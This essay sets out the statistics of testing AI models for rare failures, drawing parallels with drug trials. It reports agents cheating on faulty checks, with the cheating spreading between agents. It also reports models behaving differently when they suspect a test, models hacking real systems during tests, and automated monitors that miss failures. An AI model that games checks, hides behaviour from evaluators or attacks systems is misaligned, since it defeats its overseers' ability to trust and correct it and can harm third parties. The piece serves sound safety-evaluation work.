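### More than a billion conversations a week

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products each week. Suppose that each of them has one conversation, and that the developer has run 1,500 tests without seeing a certain kind of failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%:

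0.002 × 1,200,000,000 = 2.4 million failures a week

To bring the upper limit down to one failure a week, the developer would need a clean record over

3 × 1,200,000,000 = 3.6 billion tests

A drug that harmed none of the 1,500 patients it was tested in could still harm 2,000 people if a million took it. An AI model tested to E1's figure could fail many more times in total, because it would be used far more.

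A large developer could afford to run 3.6 billion tests at one cent each, for a total of $36 million. At $10 each, a plausible price for a task that takes an agent several hours, the same number of tests would cost $36 billion.

Someone or something must also check the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A quick scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. So checking results on this scale is possible, at least for one kind of failure. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because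 it overlooked a set of tests that turned out to have internet access.

Automated checkers make mistakes too. AISI refined a monitor for cheating by checking it against examples that people had identified, and still described the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If a checker misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean tests rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it wrongly flags 1 clean test in 100,000, people will have to read about 36,000 false alarms after 3.6 billion tests.

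These figures cover one kind of failure. With 1,000 kinds, the formula for many possible harms gives about 12 billion tests to limit each kind to one failure a week. Colombi and colleagues proved that if the list of kinds has no end, the number of tests alone sets no useful limit.

A target of one failure a week would be far too strict for wrong cooking times and far too lenient for usable instructions for a biological weapon. Running a minimum number of tests can give good evidence about common, moderate failures, as E1 does for drugs. For a failure that must never happen, a developer needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that a separate safeguard would prevent it.

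### Failures that spread between agents

The rule of three assumes that test results are independent of each other. That is reasonable if the developer restarts the model for each test, but agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of checks, one of which was faulty. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty check, or report the fault. Among agents using one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

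Catching the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved one of the 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A developer who tested this model only on its own would have estimated a cheating rate of 7%. More tests of the same kind would have made that estimate more precise but no closer to 94%.

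Testing whole teams would help, but a large number of agents would then provide less evidence than the number suggests. If the results within a network of 256 agents had a correlation of 0.1, the network would provide about as much information as 10 independent agents. A developer could run 100 such networks, or 25,600 agents, and get the equivalent of fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

One exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty check in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But cheating can also start without being planted. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader, and the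 trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

Small details of a test can affect an agent's behavior as much as other agents do. In one of Vaid's experiments, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they worked with an empty record. When the instructions also stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible checks, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

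Failures can also cluster because tests share a flaw. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its search happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%. The two rates cover different models and mixtures of tasks, and a customer could not use either to predict how often a model will fail in ordinary work.

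### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is, or may be, under test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

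A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. For Mythos 5.2's system card, the document that describes a new model's tests, Anthropic tried to measure how often this awareness affected the model's choices. Investigators used tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

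A small experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task designed to tempt a model into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

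Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 1% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,500 trials, only 60 trials can produce a failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure falls from over 99% to 45%. If no failure appears, the correct upper limit on the failure rate when the model does not suspect a test is 5%, not 0.2%. A model that suspected a test equally often in real use would fail less there too, so the bias depends on how much its rate of suspicion differs between testing and use, which developers rarely know.

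Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its human targets were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

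In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones. A minimum number of tests chosen for one generation of models might therefore provide a different level of assurance for the next.

### Persistent users and long tasks

Patients don't usually try to make a drug harm them, but some users of AI models try to get harmful answers, and they can ask as often as the developer allows. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

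Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this with 313 harmful requests and five small, publicly downloadable models. They first took one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, and then had each model answer every request 10,000 times with the usual randomness. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model. Rewording a request, even without trying to defeat the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

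Testing 313 requests once each can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against a determined user. Larger commercial models may resist better, and their developers can block an account that sends the same dangerous request thousands of times. But a user can also learn from each refusal and change the next request, and no fixed set of tests can represent that behavior.

Long conversations and tasks are a rough counterpart to E1's six-month and one-year groups. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they stayed in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% instead of 70%. Seeing an accepted cheat seems to have mattered mostly while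 it remained in the conversation.

Many short tests would miss an effect that appears only late in a run, just as a total in patient-years can hide a late harm. Suppose an agent begins to ignore its instructions only after 1,000 steps. A developer could run 100,000 tests of ten steps each, a million steps in all, and never see it. A thousand tests of 2,000 steps each could reveal it.

### Estimating what the tests did not find

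A drug trial records whether each patient had the event. With an AI model, a tester can repeat a request many times and estimate the probability of a harmful answer. That estimate can warn of a risk even if the request has never caused a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in a much larger number of requests. The method has three steps:

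- Estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each request in a test set, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
- Take the ten requests with the highest scores, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
- Extend the line to find the probability that only one request in 100,000, for example, would exceed.

Suppose that 1 request in 100 causes a failure with probability p above 1 in 10,000, and 1 request in 1,000 does so with probability above 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If that ratio holds, two more tenfold increases bring −ln p to 3.9, which means the worst of 100,000 requests would cause a failure in about 2% of attempts. A tester who ran each of the original 1,000 requests once might well have seen no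 failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

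These results are encouraging, but they do not reach the scale of real use. The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many requests as the test set, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion conversations means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that users do not adapt to the model. It also relies on only ten requests, so an unlucky test set can make the forecast inaccurate.

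Angell and colleagues deal with a narrower problem, which is how to estimate a very small probability for one request without running it tens of thousands of times. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version of it, collect answers from that version, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h × (P/Q)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. P is the probability that the real model would give that answer, and Q is the probability that the altered version would. Suppose the altered version gives a harmful answer in 100 of 500 runs, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Running the real model 500 times would have only a 5% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

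The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling and took 10 to 20 times fewer runs. But a tester needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. The altered version must also fail in the same ways as the real one. If the altered version seldom gives the real model's most dangerous kinds of answers, the estimate will probably be too low.

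Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying past use. They take recorded conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have the new model answer instead. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from earlier use or a small trial release, so that the sample resembles what customers ask. Such tests should also be harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Replay works less well for long conversations, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model. To replay an agent's work, the developer would have to recreate the files and websites the agent used. Past conversations also can't include uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

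### Staged release

A developer can also learn from real use while limiting the number of people exposed. Suppose it releases a model for 1,500 conversations, then multiplies the number by ten after each stage that passes without a serious failure. After n conversations with no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, so at every stage the next 10n conversations should produce no more than about 30 failures on average. Six increases would take the developer from 1,500 conversations to more than a billion.

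Finding a problem after 30 cases would be acceptable for many failures, but even one case would be too many if the failure could kill thousands of people. Staged release offers little protection against such failures. Staged release also depends on noticing failures quickly. If a model gives someone bad medical advice, the harm may appear months later, and the developer may never hear of it. The early users may be unusually careful, while people who intend harm wait for the full release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the model and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't stop the release partway.

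Forecasting could make the stages safer by letting the developer pause before the first failure. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest probability of a dangerous answer to any one real request, and using its growth to predict how much longer a release can continue at low risk.

### Which parts of E1 could carry over

The most useful part of E1 to copy is probably its statement of what rate of harm can be ruled out if no harm is seen in the one-year group. An AI developer could report how many different situations it tested, how many times it repeated each one, and what failure rate the results rule out under those conditions. The developer could also choose the rate first and let it determine the amount of testing. Colombi and colleagues describe stopping rules under which sampling continues until the upper limit on the rate falls below a chosen threshold.

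The obvious objection is that companies would choose easy tests. A developer could reach any minimum with thousands of harmless requests, and the resulting figure would be misleadingly precise. Independent testers could write some of the tests and keep them secret, but a model might still recognise them as tests.

A separate minimum for long tasks would also make sense, because the earlier part of a conversation can greatly affect what comes later. The length would be hard to choose, because AI developers know even less about late failures in agents that work for weeks than E1's drafters knew about late harms from drugs. It would be reasonable to start with the longest task for which the company sells the model, but such tests are expensive, and the lengths would need frequent revision.

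E1's exceptions are harder to apply to AI. It makes sense to test AI models more, as with drugs, when they have many users, could cause severe harm or show early warning signs. But the exception that allows less testing for drugs with few users does not suit AI. The people AISI's test put at risk were not users of Mythos 5. An agent with ten users could damage computer systems that millions of people depend on, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much testing it needs.

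AI developers are in some ways better placed than drug companies to monitor their products after release. They can examine conversations as they happen, within the limits of privacy, and can take only hours to correct or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. But a promise to monitor can be an easy way to avoid testing beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the studies that companies had agreed to do on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, even though the regulator could withdraw their products.
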